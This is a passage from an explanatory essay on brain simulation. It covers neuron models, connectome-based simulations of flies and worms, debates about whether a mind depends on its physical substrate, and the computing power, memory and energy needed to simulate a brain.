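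Point neurons, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire cell in the previous section, restore the spikes but discard the neuron's shape, so an input at the tip of a distant branch counts as much as one beside the cell body. They also use a threshold and a reset in place of the machinery that produces a spike.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described that machinery in 1952, after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Their membrane equation is

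*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*_Na *m*³*h* (*V* − *E*_Na) − *g*_K *n*⁴ (*V* − *E*_K) − *g*_L (*V* − *E*_L)

Here *V* is the voltage across the membrane and *C* is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge. The left side is the current that charges the membrane. *I* is the current from outside, through an electrode or from synapses. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. Each is a conductance, which measures how easily ions pass, multiplied by the difference between *V* and the voltage *E* at which that current would stop.

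The constants *g*_Na and *g*_K are the conductances with every channel open. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* run from 0 to 1 and give the fraction of each kind of gate that is open. A sodium channel conducts only when three *m* gates and one *h* gate are open, hence *m*³*h*, and a potassium channel needs four open *n* gates. Each gate variable has its own equation. For *m* it is

d*m*/d*t* = α(*V*)(1 − *m*) − β(*V*)*m*

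where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage, and this dependence produces the spike. A rise in voltage opens the fast *m* gates, sodium rushes in, and the voltage rises further. The slower *h* gates then shut off the sodium while the *n* gates let potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. With Hodgkin and Huxley's constants, about one sodium channel in 11,000 is open at rest. If an experimenter suddenly moves the voltage from −65 to −20 mV and holds it there, about one in seven is open within a millisecond.

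A compartment model divides the neuron into segments and gives each segment an equation of this kind, with its own mix of channels. The equation also includes a term, *g*_a(*V*_neighbour − *V*), for the current from each neighbouring segment. A detailed model of one cell can require thousands of coupled equations. It still represents channels by the smooth average of a large population, and it usually leaves out the chemistry that builds, moves and modifies them.

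Molecular models restore some of that chemistry. They may include single channels opening at random, calcium diffusing through a synapse, or the enzymes that strengthen a connection during learning. They still leave out the positions of most atoms. Modellers generally apply them to a synapse or a small piece of a cell because a whole neuron contains too many molecules to track.

### A fly brain built from identical neurons

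The best evidence that point neurons can be enough comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated all 127,400 neurons in a proofread version of the fly brain's connectome. They gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation and constants, so the neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

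A neuron in the model rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV. When it fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it contacts 1.8 ms later, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction depends on the firing neuron's likely transmitter, which a separate classifier predicted from electron-microscope images. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate inhibit their targets in the model, and all others excite them.

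The team took every constant from earlier work except the strength of a single synapse. They set this to 0.275 mV so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a feeding motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The input from each spike decays with a time constant of 5 ms, too fast for the membrane, whose time constant is 20 ms, to respond fully. Solving the model's equations for one spike through one synapse gives a peak voltage change of about 0.043 mV, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire.

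A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Driving the simulated sugar-sensing neurons on one side made MN9 fire more strongly on the opposite side, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food. To check that the wiring was responsible, the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar input then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the true wiring.

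A more demanding test involved taste neurons that carry a receptor called Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, they suppressed MN9, but too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. The team then activated the neurons in living flies using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The flies extended the proboscis less often for weak sugar, but strong sugar overcame the effect.

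The model also correctly predicted the response of a circuit that its makers had not used to set the synapse strength. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae contact the same grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses. Judging by these counts, both groups should excite it. In the simulation only the first group did so strongly, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. Silencing three inhibitory neurons in the simulation allows the second group to excite the grooming neuron, so inhibition from these three may explain the difference, which experiments can test.

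Press reports give the model's accuracy as both 91% and 95%. The paper's overall figure is 91%, the share of 164 tested predictions that agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions were about whether a type of neuron responds to a taste, triggers a movement or is needed for a movement. The figure doesn't measure how closely the model's firing rates match those of real neurons, and Shiu and colleagues think its absolute rates are probably inaccurate.

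The 95% may come from one part of the evidence, a screen in which the team switched on each of 106 cell types in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But because only 14 types moved the proboscis at all, predicting "no" every time would have been 87% accurate. The model's more impressive result is that it found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this screen is 84%.

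Several of the errors may come from biology the model leaves out. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in living flies but not in the simulation. It appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which may normally hold the feeding circuit back. Neurons in the simulation never fire without input, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model's prediction for another neuron, Usnea, was also wrong. Usnea's role in feeding seems to depend on neuropeptides, which are small protein-like signalling molecules. When researchers disabled a gene for processing neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent.

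The model has no variable for hunger either, although a fly's response to sugar depends on when it last ate. This omission matters less when simulating a one-second reaction than when simulating a day of foraging, and it would matter to anyone using the embodied fly that engineers later built on this model.

### Wiring plus a task

Giving every neuron the same constants is biologically wrong. A connectome shows how many synapses join two cells, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly a cell responds. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, inferred these missing values from what the circuit has to do.

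Their model covers the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The neurons have smoothly varying voltages and don't spike, like many real neurons in the early visual system. All cells of a type share the same constants, as do all connections between the same two types, which leaves 734 free parameters. A model without the connectome would need well over a million. The team adjusted these parameters by deep learning, without recordings of neural activity, until the network could help estimate the direction and speed of motion in video clips. Different parameter values can work about equally well, so they trained 50 versions.

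They then compared the model's neurons with results from 26 published studies. The median prediction across the trained versions correctly identified whether a cell responds more strongly to brightening or darkening light for all 32 cell types where experiments had established this. It also identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones. Because these predictions concern individual cell types inside the circuit, they are much better evidence of a shared mechanism than success at the video task would be.

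This success may depend partly on neurons being sparsely connected. In a separate test, the team built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct their activity from the wiring and the task alone. With 10% of possible connections present, the reconstructed activity had a median correlation of 0.85 with the original. With 80% present, the correlation fell to 0.38, because many more settings of the connections could solve the task.

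### How much happens inside one neuron

Fly neurons are small, and many of those in the visual system have nearly the same voltage throughout. The large pyramidal neurons of the mammalian cortex have long, branching dendrites that receive thousands of inputs, and a point-neuron model treats all those inputs alike.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured what this leaves out by finding how large an artificial network must be to mimic one neuron. They trained networks to predict a neuron's spikes to the millisecond from the spikes arriving at its synapses. One artificial unit was enough to mimic an integrate-and-fire neuron. They needed seven layers of 128 channels each to mimic a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal cell from rat cortex.

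Much of the difference comes from NMDA receptors, which pass current only if their transmitter is present and the local voltage is already high enough. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours are active too. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), found that a network with a single hidden layer could mimic a version of the cell without NMDA receptors.

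The network's depth partly reflects the type of model used, though people sometimes cite this result as though every cortical neuron contained a deep network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original network comes close to its best performance with four layers. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a model better suited to the problem, with internal variables that decay slowly, as many quantities in a real neuron do. It predicted spikes to the same standard with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. A version that first summed neighbouring synapses needed only about 8,000.

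Even the efficient model is much more complex than a point neuron. It needed between 10 and 20 slowly decaying variables to be accurate, while an integrate-and-fire neuron has one voltage. It also lost accuracy when Spieler and colleagues simplified how it combined inputs. This suggests that dendrites combine inputs in a way that a simple sum can't reproduce, but a modeller can capture it without thousands of equations. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) train artificial networks to replace detailed neurons in models of cortical circuits, so that the simulations need less computation.

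All these networks learned from a compartment model, so they can't capture anything that model left out. They are also less useful for some experiments. To predict the effect of a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, a researcher can remove the receptors from a compartment model, but would have to retrain the network that replaces it. In the terms used earlier, the network may emulate the brain at the level of whole cells while only simulating what happens inside them.

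### Signals that the wiring doesn't show

A connectome can also mislead because neurons communicate by routes it doesn't show. The worm *C. elegans* is a good test case because its connectome is the most mature of any animal's. Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

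They compared the responses with a connectome-based simulation that accounted for every path through the network. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall fit was worse than predicting the average response for every pair. The simulation might have had the right connections but the wrong strengths, so the team refitted the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor.

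They then tested mutant worms that can't properly release the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides and some other transmitters. Signals in these worms matched the wiring somewhat better than in normal worms. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal passed in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs are candidates for purely "wireless" communication. Some of these signals arrived in under a second, so peptides can act fast enough to matter even in a simulation of brief behaviour.

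The worms were immobilised and genetically modified in ways that made them sluggish, and the simulation's other assumptions could explain part of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues point out that peptides spread by diffusion, which may work more slowly in larger brains. Still, the worm's peptide signalling network is extensive. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines gene expression and receptor data into a draft map of it, and several of the network's hubs are neurons that biologists have hardly studied.

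There is less evidence on glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain. Glia clear transmitters and potassium from the space around neurons, and modellers usually treat them as support cells. Yu Mu and colleagues reported in 2019 that glia can also affect behaviour. When a larval zebrafish in virtual reality tries to swim and gets nowhere, activity builds up in its glia until the fish gives up, and interfering with the glia disrupts this response. A modeller could represent this function with an extra variable instead of simulating glia, but would first have to know that the function exists.

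Neurons also influence one another through the electric fields their currents create. In slices of rat cortex, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found in 2011 that such fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 mV, yet could shift the timing of its spikes, especially when the field varied slowly. The effect on each cell is small, but a field reaches many cells at once. It is unknown whether leaving these fields out of a simulation would change the simulated animal's behaviour.

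### Whether the scales come apart

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru draw a stronger conclusion from facts like these. Their summary, *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026), describes a view called biological computationalism. On this view, brains compute, but they differ from conventional computers in three respects. They mix discrete events with continuous change, their processes are "scale-inseparable", and limits on energy shape what they compute. By "scale-inseparable", Milinkovic and Aru mean that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate", so nobody can separate the algorithm from the physical parts that carry it out.

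We can state the issue more exactly with the notation from the first section, in which the rule *f* updates a brain's detailed state *x* under input *I*, and *g* maps detailed states to coarser ones. The coarse level is good enough for a simulation if there is a rule *F* such that

*g*(*f*(*I*, *x*)) ≈ *F*(*I*, *g*(*x*))

for every state the brain is likely to enter. In other words, the coarse state and the input are enough to predict the next coarse state, and the details underneath make no difference larger than the brain's own noise. Usnea is a case where this fails, because flies with the same wiring behave differently depending on whether that neuron can process peptides.

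If Milinkovic and Aru are right, no useful coarse level of a brain meets this condition. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) replies that engineers build layers into computers to make them easier to understand, and evolution had no reason to do so. That explains why brains lack clearly separated layers, but it doesn't settle whether an approximate layer exists. Nobody designed gases, but their temperature and pressure still predict how they behave.

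The fly models suggest that, for some purposes, a brain's computation can be approximately separated from its biological implementation. A network of 127,400 identical point neurons mostly succeeded at predicting feeding circuits, and it should have failed if every change in the implementation changed the computation in a way that mattered. Its failures came where hidden details, such as peptides and background firing, altered the coarse state. The degree of separability therefore seems to vary with the circuit, the behaviour and the length of time.

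Even if some important behaviour depends on every scale at once, simulating it is still possible in principle, though it takes more computation. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations already couple two scales, since the voltage opens channels and the channels change the voltage. A program updates both at every step, and it can add calcium, energy supply and gene activity to the same loop.

Keeping more biological detail can greatly increase the computation required. The model has to track more variables for each cell, and its time steps must be short enough for the fastest process, even when the behaviour of interest is slow. With steps of 0.01 ms, simulating one day of learning takes 8.6 billion steps. More detail also adds unknown constants. A compartment model whose channel densities are guesses may predict a circuit's behaviour worse than a point-neuron model with one well-chosen constant, so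 it isn't safe to include everything in case it matters.

The reply also doesn't affect Milinkovic and Aru's conclusion about consciousness. They suggest that a conscious machine may need hardware whose own physical processes are hybrid, scale-inseparable and limited by energy, though they don't claim that only carbon-based systems can have minds. Simulating such processes on a conventional chip doesn't give the chip those properties. Their argument is weaker on why consciousness would require them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they haven't yet established that these features are part of what consciousness is, rather than just how biology happens to produce it.

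### Roles that few things can fill

Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, raises a related worry from within functionalism. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that creatures with different physical make-ups share some psychological states. Cao considers this much less likely now, because a function limits which physical systems can perform it, and neuroscientists have found that the brain's functions involve far more than all-or-nothing electrical signals.

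If a neuron's role is only to turn incoming spikes into outgoing ones, many devices could fill it. Far fewer could if the role also includes releasing a peptide that drifts to distant cells, responding to hormones from the gut, and rebuilding the neuron's own synapses with use. The more of these functions we count as part of the role, the more a replacement has to resemble a living cell. The functional description alone excludes most alternatives, so Cao doesn't need to claim that living material is special in itself.

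Weiskopf (2020), in *Functional kinds in the special sciences*, defends multiple realisability against earlier critics. He compares species and argues that physically different mechanisms in early vision converge on the same functional properties, and that these mechanisms count as different by the critics' own standards. This is good evidence against the claim that each function has only one possible mechanism. But like the comparison of octopuses with people, it doesn't test whether silicon could have the same functional properties.

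Cao's argument applies directly to artificial neurons placed in a living brain. Such a neuron would have to release real peptides, because the neighbouring cells respond only to real ones. In a full simulation the neighbours are simulated too, so a number representing the peptide's concentration can affect them as the peptide would. Cao's argument therefore adds to what a simulation has to model to predict behaviour. If the goal is for the simulation to have a mind, there is also the question of whether a represented peptide fills the same role as a real one.

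### Removing a detail and measuring the loss

The right level of detail depends on what the simulation should preserve, so the modeller should decide that first. "The behaviour of a fly" is too vague to test, but "which taste neurons make a hungry fly extend its proboscis within a second" is specific enough. To answer that question, the model can probably treat hunger as constant but has to include the wiring. The modeller should also decide in advance how much error to accept, such as the amount of variation between repeated trials in the same animal.

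The next step is to change or remove one detail, then repeat the tests. Both fly teams did this:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | All synapses 30% weaker | Accuracy falls from 91% to 85% |
| Shiu and colleagues | All synapses 30% stronger | Accuracy falls to 88% |
| Shiu and colleagues | Inhibition 50% weaker | Accuracy falls to 88% |
| Shiu and colleagues | Glutamate excites instead of inhibiting | False positives in the screen rise from 1% to 16%; bitter taste no longer suppresses feeding |
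| Lappalainen and colleagues | Random constants for cells and synapses | Preference for light or dark survives; motion direction is poorly predicted |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | No synapse counts, only which cells connect | Cells still respond selectively to direction, but often to the wrong one |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Four subtypes of T4 merged into one, and likewise T5 | No loss |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | All excitatory cells merged into one type, and likewise inhibitory cells | As poor as random constants |

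For these behaviours, a simulation needs the sign of each connection more than its exact strength. The table also shows why modellers have to choose the behaviour before deciding how much detail to keep. Random constants do little harm to a model of light and dark preferences but ruin a model of motion.

The comparison is fairer if the modeller refits the remaining parameters after each removal, as Lappalainen and colleagues did when they retrained their networks. Otherwise, any loss of performance may only reflect poorly tuned parameters. It also helps to remove details in combination. Spieler and colleagues found that longer memory timescales could partly make up for missing ones of around 25 ms, so removing either alone would understate how much the neuron depends on having some slow memory. The tests should include interventions as well as undisturbed activity. *A data-driven biology-based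 network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes stimulating simulated worm neurons one at a time, for comparison with Randi and colleagues' measurements.

Removing details from a model can't show whether it needs peptides if it never included them. Experimenters can instead remove the detail from the animal, as Randi and colleagues did with their mutant worms. If the animal's behaviour changes by more than the tolerance, the model needs that detail or something that has the same effect. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to help decide which details to keep, before anyone makes the same choices for a mammal. This procedure works for behaviour and neural activity because experimenters can measure them, but there is no agreed way to measure how leaving out a detail affects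 consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over conscious machines to rival views about which level of description matters.

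## Working out the computing power, memory, time and energy

The size of the computer depends largely on how much detail the modeller keeps. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the requirements radically uncertain, but they make the question manageable by estimating them for two models.

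The model that needs less computation has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons joined by synapses of fixed strength. In the other model, each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen after heavy use.

### From one neuron to a whole brain

For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates come to between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second and between 15 and 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. An operation is one addition or multiplication. Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.

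A rough check supports these figures. An integrate-and-fire neuron needs at most about 40 operations per simulated millisecond, or 40,000 per simulated second, so most of the 0.3 million must be used for synapses. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment needs a few hundred to over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond, so five of them need a few million per simulated second, close to the upper figure. If each stored number takes four bytes, 15 kilobytes hold 3,750 numbers, and most of these must describe synapses too.

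The estimate makes sense only for an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many simulators instead update everything every 0.1 ms. Updating 3,750 numbers that often would mean 37.5 million updates per second, about ten times the upper estimate.

The table multiplies the mouse's per-neuron figures by its 70 million neurons, then by the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. It converts the results into numbers of accelerators, the GPU-like chips that do most of the computing in AI data centres. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 1 petaFLOP/s at low precision and has 80 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, has 288 gigabytes.

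| | Mouse | Human, at mouse rates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.02–0.28 petaFLOP/s | 26–340 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1.3–2.6 petabytes |
| H100s needed for the arithmetic | 1 | 26–340 |
| H100s needed for the memory | 14–27 | 16,000–32,000 |
| Blackwell Ultras needed for the memory | 4–8 | 4,500–9,000 |

The figures in the human column are probably too low. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole human brain. At the top of that range, storing one four-byte number per synapse would take 4 petabytes, and most models store several. Both models also leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity. Without long-term plasticity, the simulated person could not form new memories. If a neuron needed 250 compartments instead of five, the upper figure for computing power would rise from 340 to about 17,000 petaFLOP/s.

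Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues reported in 2020 that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synapses than the corresponding neurons in mice. If human neurons resemble those of macaques, scaling up from the mouse overstates the number of synapses per neuron, though this seems unlikely to make up for everything the models leave out.

### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

A few hundred chips could do the arithmetic for the human model in the table, but its memory requirement raises the number to tens of thousands. This is because a brain has an enormous number of synapses that each do very little, whereas accelerators are best at doing a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch.

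The speed of memory matters as well as its size. Each processor in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has 32 gigabytes of fast memory and can read it at about 4 terabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes 8 ms. If synapses filled that memory and the program had to read every one at each 0.1 ms step, the simulation would run at least 80 times slower than the brain, however fast the processor did the arithmetic.

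An event-driven program avoids most of this reading. Human cortical neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so in any 0.1 ms step only about one neuron in several thousand fires. But each spike has thousands of targets scattered across memory, and the program must fetch each one separately to make a small change.

Many of those targets are on other chips, so the spikes have to cross a network. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) identifies this communication as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. The messages are many and small. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on LineShine in which the average message was 357 bytes. Network links typically approach full speed only with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes.

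Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by making use of the time spikes take to travel along nerve fibres in real brains. The average delay in their model was about 76 time steps, so the program could collect spikes going in the same direction and send them together, provided they arrived before their simulated deadline. Even so, the run used roughly 1% of the processors' capacity for arithmetic, sustaining 24.4 petaFLOP/s out of a combined peak of about 2,200.

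Newer computers help less than the gains in processor speed suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. At those rates, ten years makes processors about 240 times faster, memory about 10 times faster and links about 5 times faster.

### The largest runs so far

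The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, which is the computing time divided by the simulated time. A factor of 60 means that one simulated second takes a minute to compute.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, cortex-like network (2013) | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | 2,400 |
| K computer, human-scale cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 |
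| Fudan University, human-scale brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65–119 |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment | About 32 |
| 32 GPUs, macaque visual areas (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 15 |
| LineShine, human-scale brain (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not reported |

Comparing the simulations run on Fugaku and LineShine shows how much computing power detail requires. Fugaku is among the world's fastest computers, and its mouse model used 145,728 of its nodes, the separate computers that make it up. The model covers 86 brain regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. The LineShine simulation had almost 10,000 times as many neurons, but each was a simple integrate-and-fire cell.

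Another attempt at human scale is under way at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, on a computer called JUPITER, which has about 24,000 Nvidia superchips, according to IEEE Spectrum. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team has already demonstrated a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex. But the paper by Golosio and colleagues presents these numbers as a projection. Their largest actual runs used 1,024 GPUs on another computer, Leonardo in Italy. That many GPUs would hold about 230 million neurons. For larger networks, a few processes each built their own share of the network to measure memory use and construction time, without simulating any activity.

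A network can have as many neurons as a brain without having a brain's wiring. Nobody has a synapse-level map of a human brain, so modellers draw connections at random from probabilities. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks, took the number of neurons in each from MRI scans, and used a second kind of scan to set how likely each block was to connect to each of the others. The average density of connections may be about right, but no particular connection corresponds to one in a real person's brain.

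Shuffling the connection strengths in the previous section's fly simulation almost always abolished the feeding response, which suggests how much the specific wiring matters. A human-scale network with random wiring resembles the shuffled simulation more than the original. It can't contain a person's memories, because those presumably depend on which neurons connect and how strongly. The physicist Thomas Nowotny remarked of the JUPITER project that simulating a network as large as the brain is not the same as simulating the brain.

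Agreement with brain scans does little to change this. The Fudan team adjusted its model until its simulated scans resembled a volunteer's, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But each point in a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, and many different circuits could produce the same average. The K computer's cerebellum model has better evidence, since it reproduced the firing of certain cells during a reflex that steadies the eyes. The cerebellum's wiring is also unusually regular, so a statistical description of it may lose less.

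Random wiring also reduces the memory a simulation needs. A program can store the seed of a random-number generator and recreate each synapse when needed, instead of storing the synapse itself. In tests by Feng and colleagues, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works only because their simulated synapses never change. Once learning changes a synapse, or if its strength comes from a real connectome, the program has to store it. A faithful simulation of a particular brain would therefore need considerably more memory than a random network of the same size.

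### Keeping pace with the world

How slowly a simulation can run depends on its surroundings. If the simulated brain controls a robot or talks to a living person, its real-time factor has to be 1 or less. At a factor of 65, a reply that should take two seconds takes more than two minutes, and a robot that trips hits the floor long before its brain can react.

Every response has to arrive in time, so a good average speed isn't enough. Event-driven programs slow down when many neurons fire at once. The Fudan simulation went from 65 to almost 119 times slower than real time as the average firing rate rose from 7 to 30 spikes a second. A stumble or a loud noise would probably cause such a burst of firing, slowing the simulation most when a quick response matters most.

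If the world is simulated too, the brain doesn't have to run in real time. The program can pause the world while it calculates the brain's next step, then advance both together, so nothing would seem slow from inside. But if the simulation runs 65 times slower than real time, one simulated day takes just over two months, and a twenty-year upbringing takes 1,300 years. Living people could visit only by slowing themselves down to match, so the brain's companions would have to be simulated too, which requires more computing.

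Simulations of small circuits can already run in real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system called neuroAIx that runs a model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. Reaching this speed is difficult at the scale of a whole mammalian brain, where more of the spikes have to travel between chips.

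### Comparing energy with the brain's 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (Thagard, 2022) cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of the human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time. That is 25 million times as much power as the brain uses, and about the output of a nuclear power plant.

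Actual machines use less power than this, but they also simulate smaller networks. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) puts the power use of the Leonardo supercomputer's GPU section at 6 megawatts, equal to that of 300,000 human brains. The whole section could hold a network with about 35 trillion connections, roughly a fifth of the number in a human cortex.

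Comparing power alone makes a slow computer look more efficient than it is. The fair comparison is energy per simulated second, which is the power multiplied by the real-time factor. If Leonardo ran its network at a factor of 15, each simulated second would take 90 million joules, compared with 20 for a brain. A simulated world makes slowness tolerable but doesn't reduce the energy the simulation uses.

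### What neuromorphic chips change

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain's layout. They place memory beside the circuits that use it, and those circuits compute only when a spike arrives. This addresses both bottlenecks described above. These chips fall outside what we have called conventional hardware, although many are still digital.

IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million simple neurons and 256 million synapses, and uses about 70 milliwatts. Intel's Hala Point, built from its Loihi 2 chips and installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take 75 Hala Points by neuron count, or about 780 by synapse count, using the lower estimate of 100 trillion synapses. Intel gives Hala Point's maximum power as 2,600 watts, so 780 of them would use up to 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much as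 a brain. The same calculation for TrueNorth gives 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts, not counting the links between chips, which could well use more power than the chips themselves.

This is a large improvement on half a gigawatt, and researchers have started to run real connectomes on such hardware, including the fruit fly's in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025). But the power savings depend on keeping neurons simple and mostly silent. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously, are hard to fit into an event-driven scheme, and that the advantage shrinks in dense, very active networks. If simulating a brain turns out to require modeling many compartments per neuron and drifting peptides, today's neuromorphic chips will help much less.

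### Whether energy ties a mind to its material

So far energy has been a practical problem. Thagard thinks it is also a philosophical one, and argues as follows:

1. Any real system that processes information needs energy.
2. How a system obtains and uses energy depends on its materials.
3. So information processing depends on materials.
4. So substrate independence is false.

He supports the second step with biology. A brain has about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, and he accepts the theory that our ancestors could get enough energy for large brains only after they learned to cook. Using more energy also lets a brain work faster, and an animal that recognises a predator too slowly gets eaten, even if its brain would eventually have identified it. He applies the same reasoning to the idea of replacing neurons one by one with silicon chips, since the chips would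 differ from the surrounding neurons in size, timing and power supply.

The argument has a gap between the third and fourth steps. Both sides can accept that information processing needs some material and that some materials use less energy than others, because substrate independence requires only that a system keep the brain's organisation, and a computer that needs a power station could still do that. Thagard concedes that his argument isn't strictly deductive and concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

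The point about speed is stronger, but it applies only to some kinds of embedding. A robot that has to avoid traffic must think fast, and if no affordable machine can run its simulated brain in real time, then the material affects what the system can do. This problem doesn't arise in a simulated world, where predators can be slowed down along with their prey.

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) calls a system's functions practically medium independent if a formal description of the system meets two conditions. People must be able to implement it in a fundamentally different material with the resources they can reasonably expect to have, and it must account for every capacity observed in the original. If no description meets both conditions, the system is practically medium dependent. An ordinary laptop is practically medium independent because a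 description of its logic covers everything it does as a computer. Current neural-network models of the brain can be implemented in other materials, but they don't account for all of the brain's observed capacities. A model that included every relevant molecule might account for them all but require more resources than people can reasonably expect to have.

Her reason for expecting brains to fail the test comes from evolution. Suppose we want to signal with an arm. If we allow only two positions, up and down, the arm carries one bit. If we also use the angles in between, it carries much more, but the code then depends on how arms move and is harder to transfer to, say, a lamp. Neurons are expensive, so natural selection favoured brains that used as many properties of their cells as possible for signalling, including cheap local chemistry. A simple description would leave out properties that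 the brain uses, and a complete one would be too expensive to run on anything else. She concludes that human-like general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible. (The idea resembles "mortal computation", in which a program can't be separated from the particular hardware that runs it.)

The weak step in this argument is inferring that a system needs a complicated description because it uses its material's properties. One of Chirimuuta's own examples is a mechanical device that calculates integrals with a turning metal disc. The device exploits the disc's physics, but she accepts that a rigid plastic disc would work as well, and a digital computer can calculate the same integrals. A cell might likewise use thousands of molecules to produce an effect that a modeller can capture with a few variables, as Spieler and colleagues did for the electrical behaviour of a pyramidal neuron. Whether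 this is possible for all of a brain's chemistry is an empirical question that can't be settled by pointing to evolution's thrift.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects on different grounds. She agrees that the physical properties of neurons affect how brains process information, but says that a computation, as a formal system, is still independent of its medium. Chirimuuta replies that this is of little interest if the only other way to run the computation is a data centre the size of Asia. They are largely answering different questions. Drayson defends the claim that another material could in principle run the computation, while Chirimuuta asks whether the resources needed are within reach, which was one of the three separate conditions at the start. A plan to build a mind can fail because it needs too many resources, but that doesn't show that such a mind is impossible.

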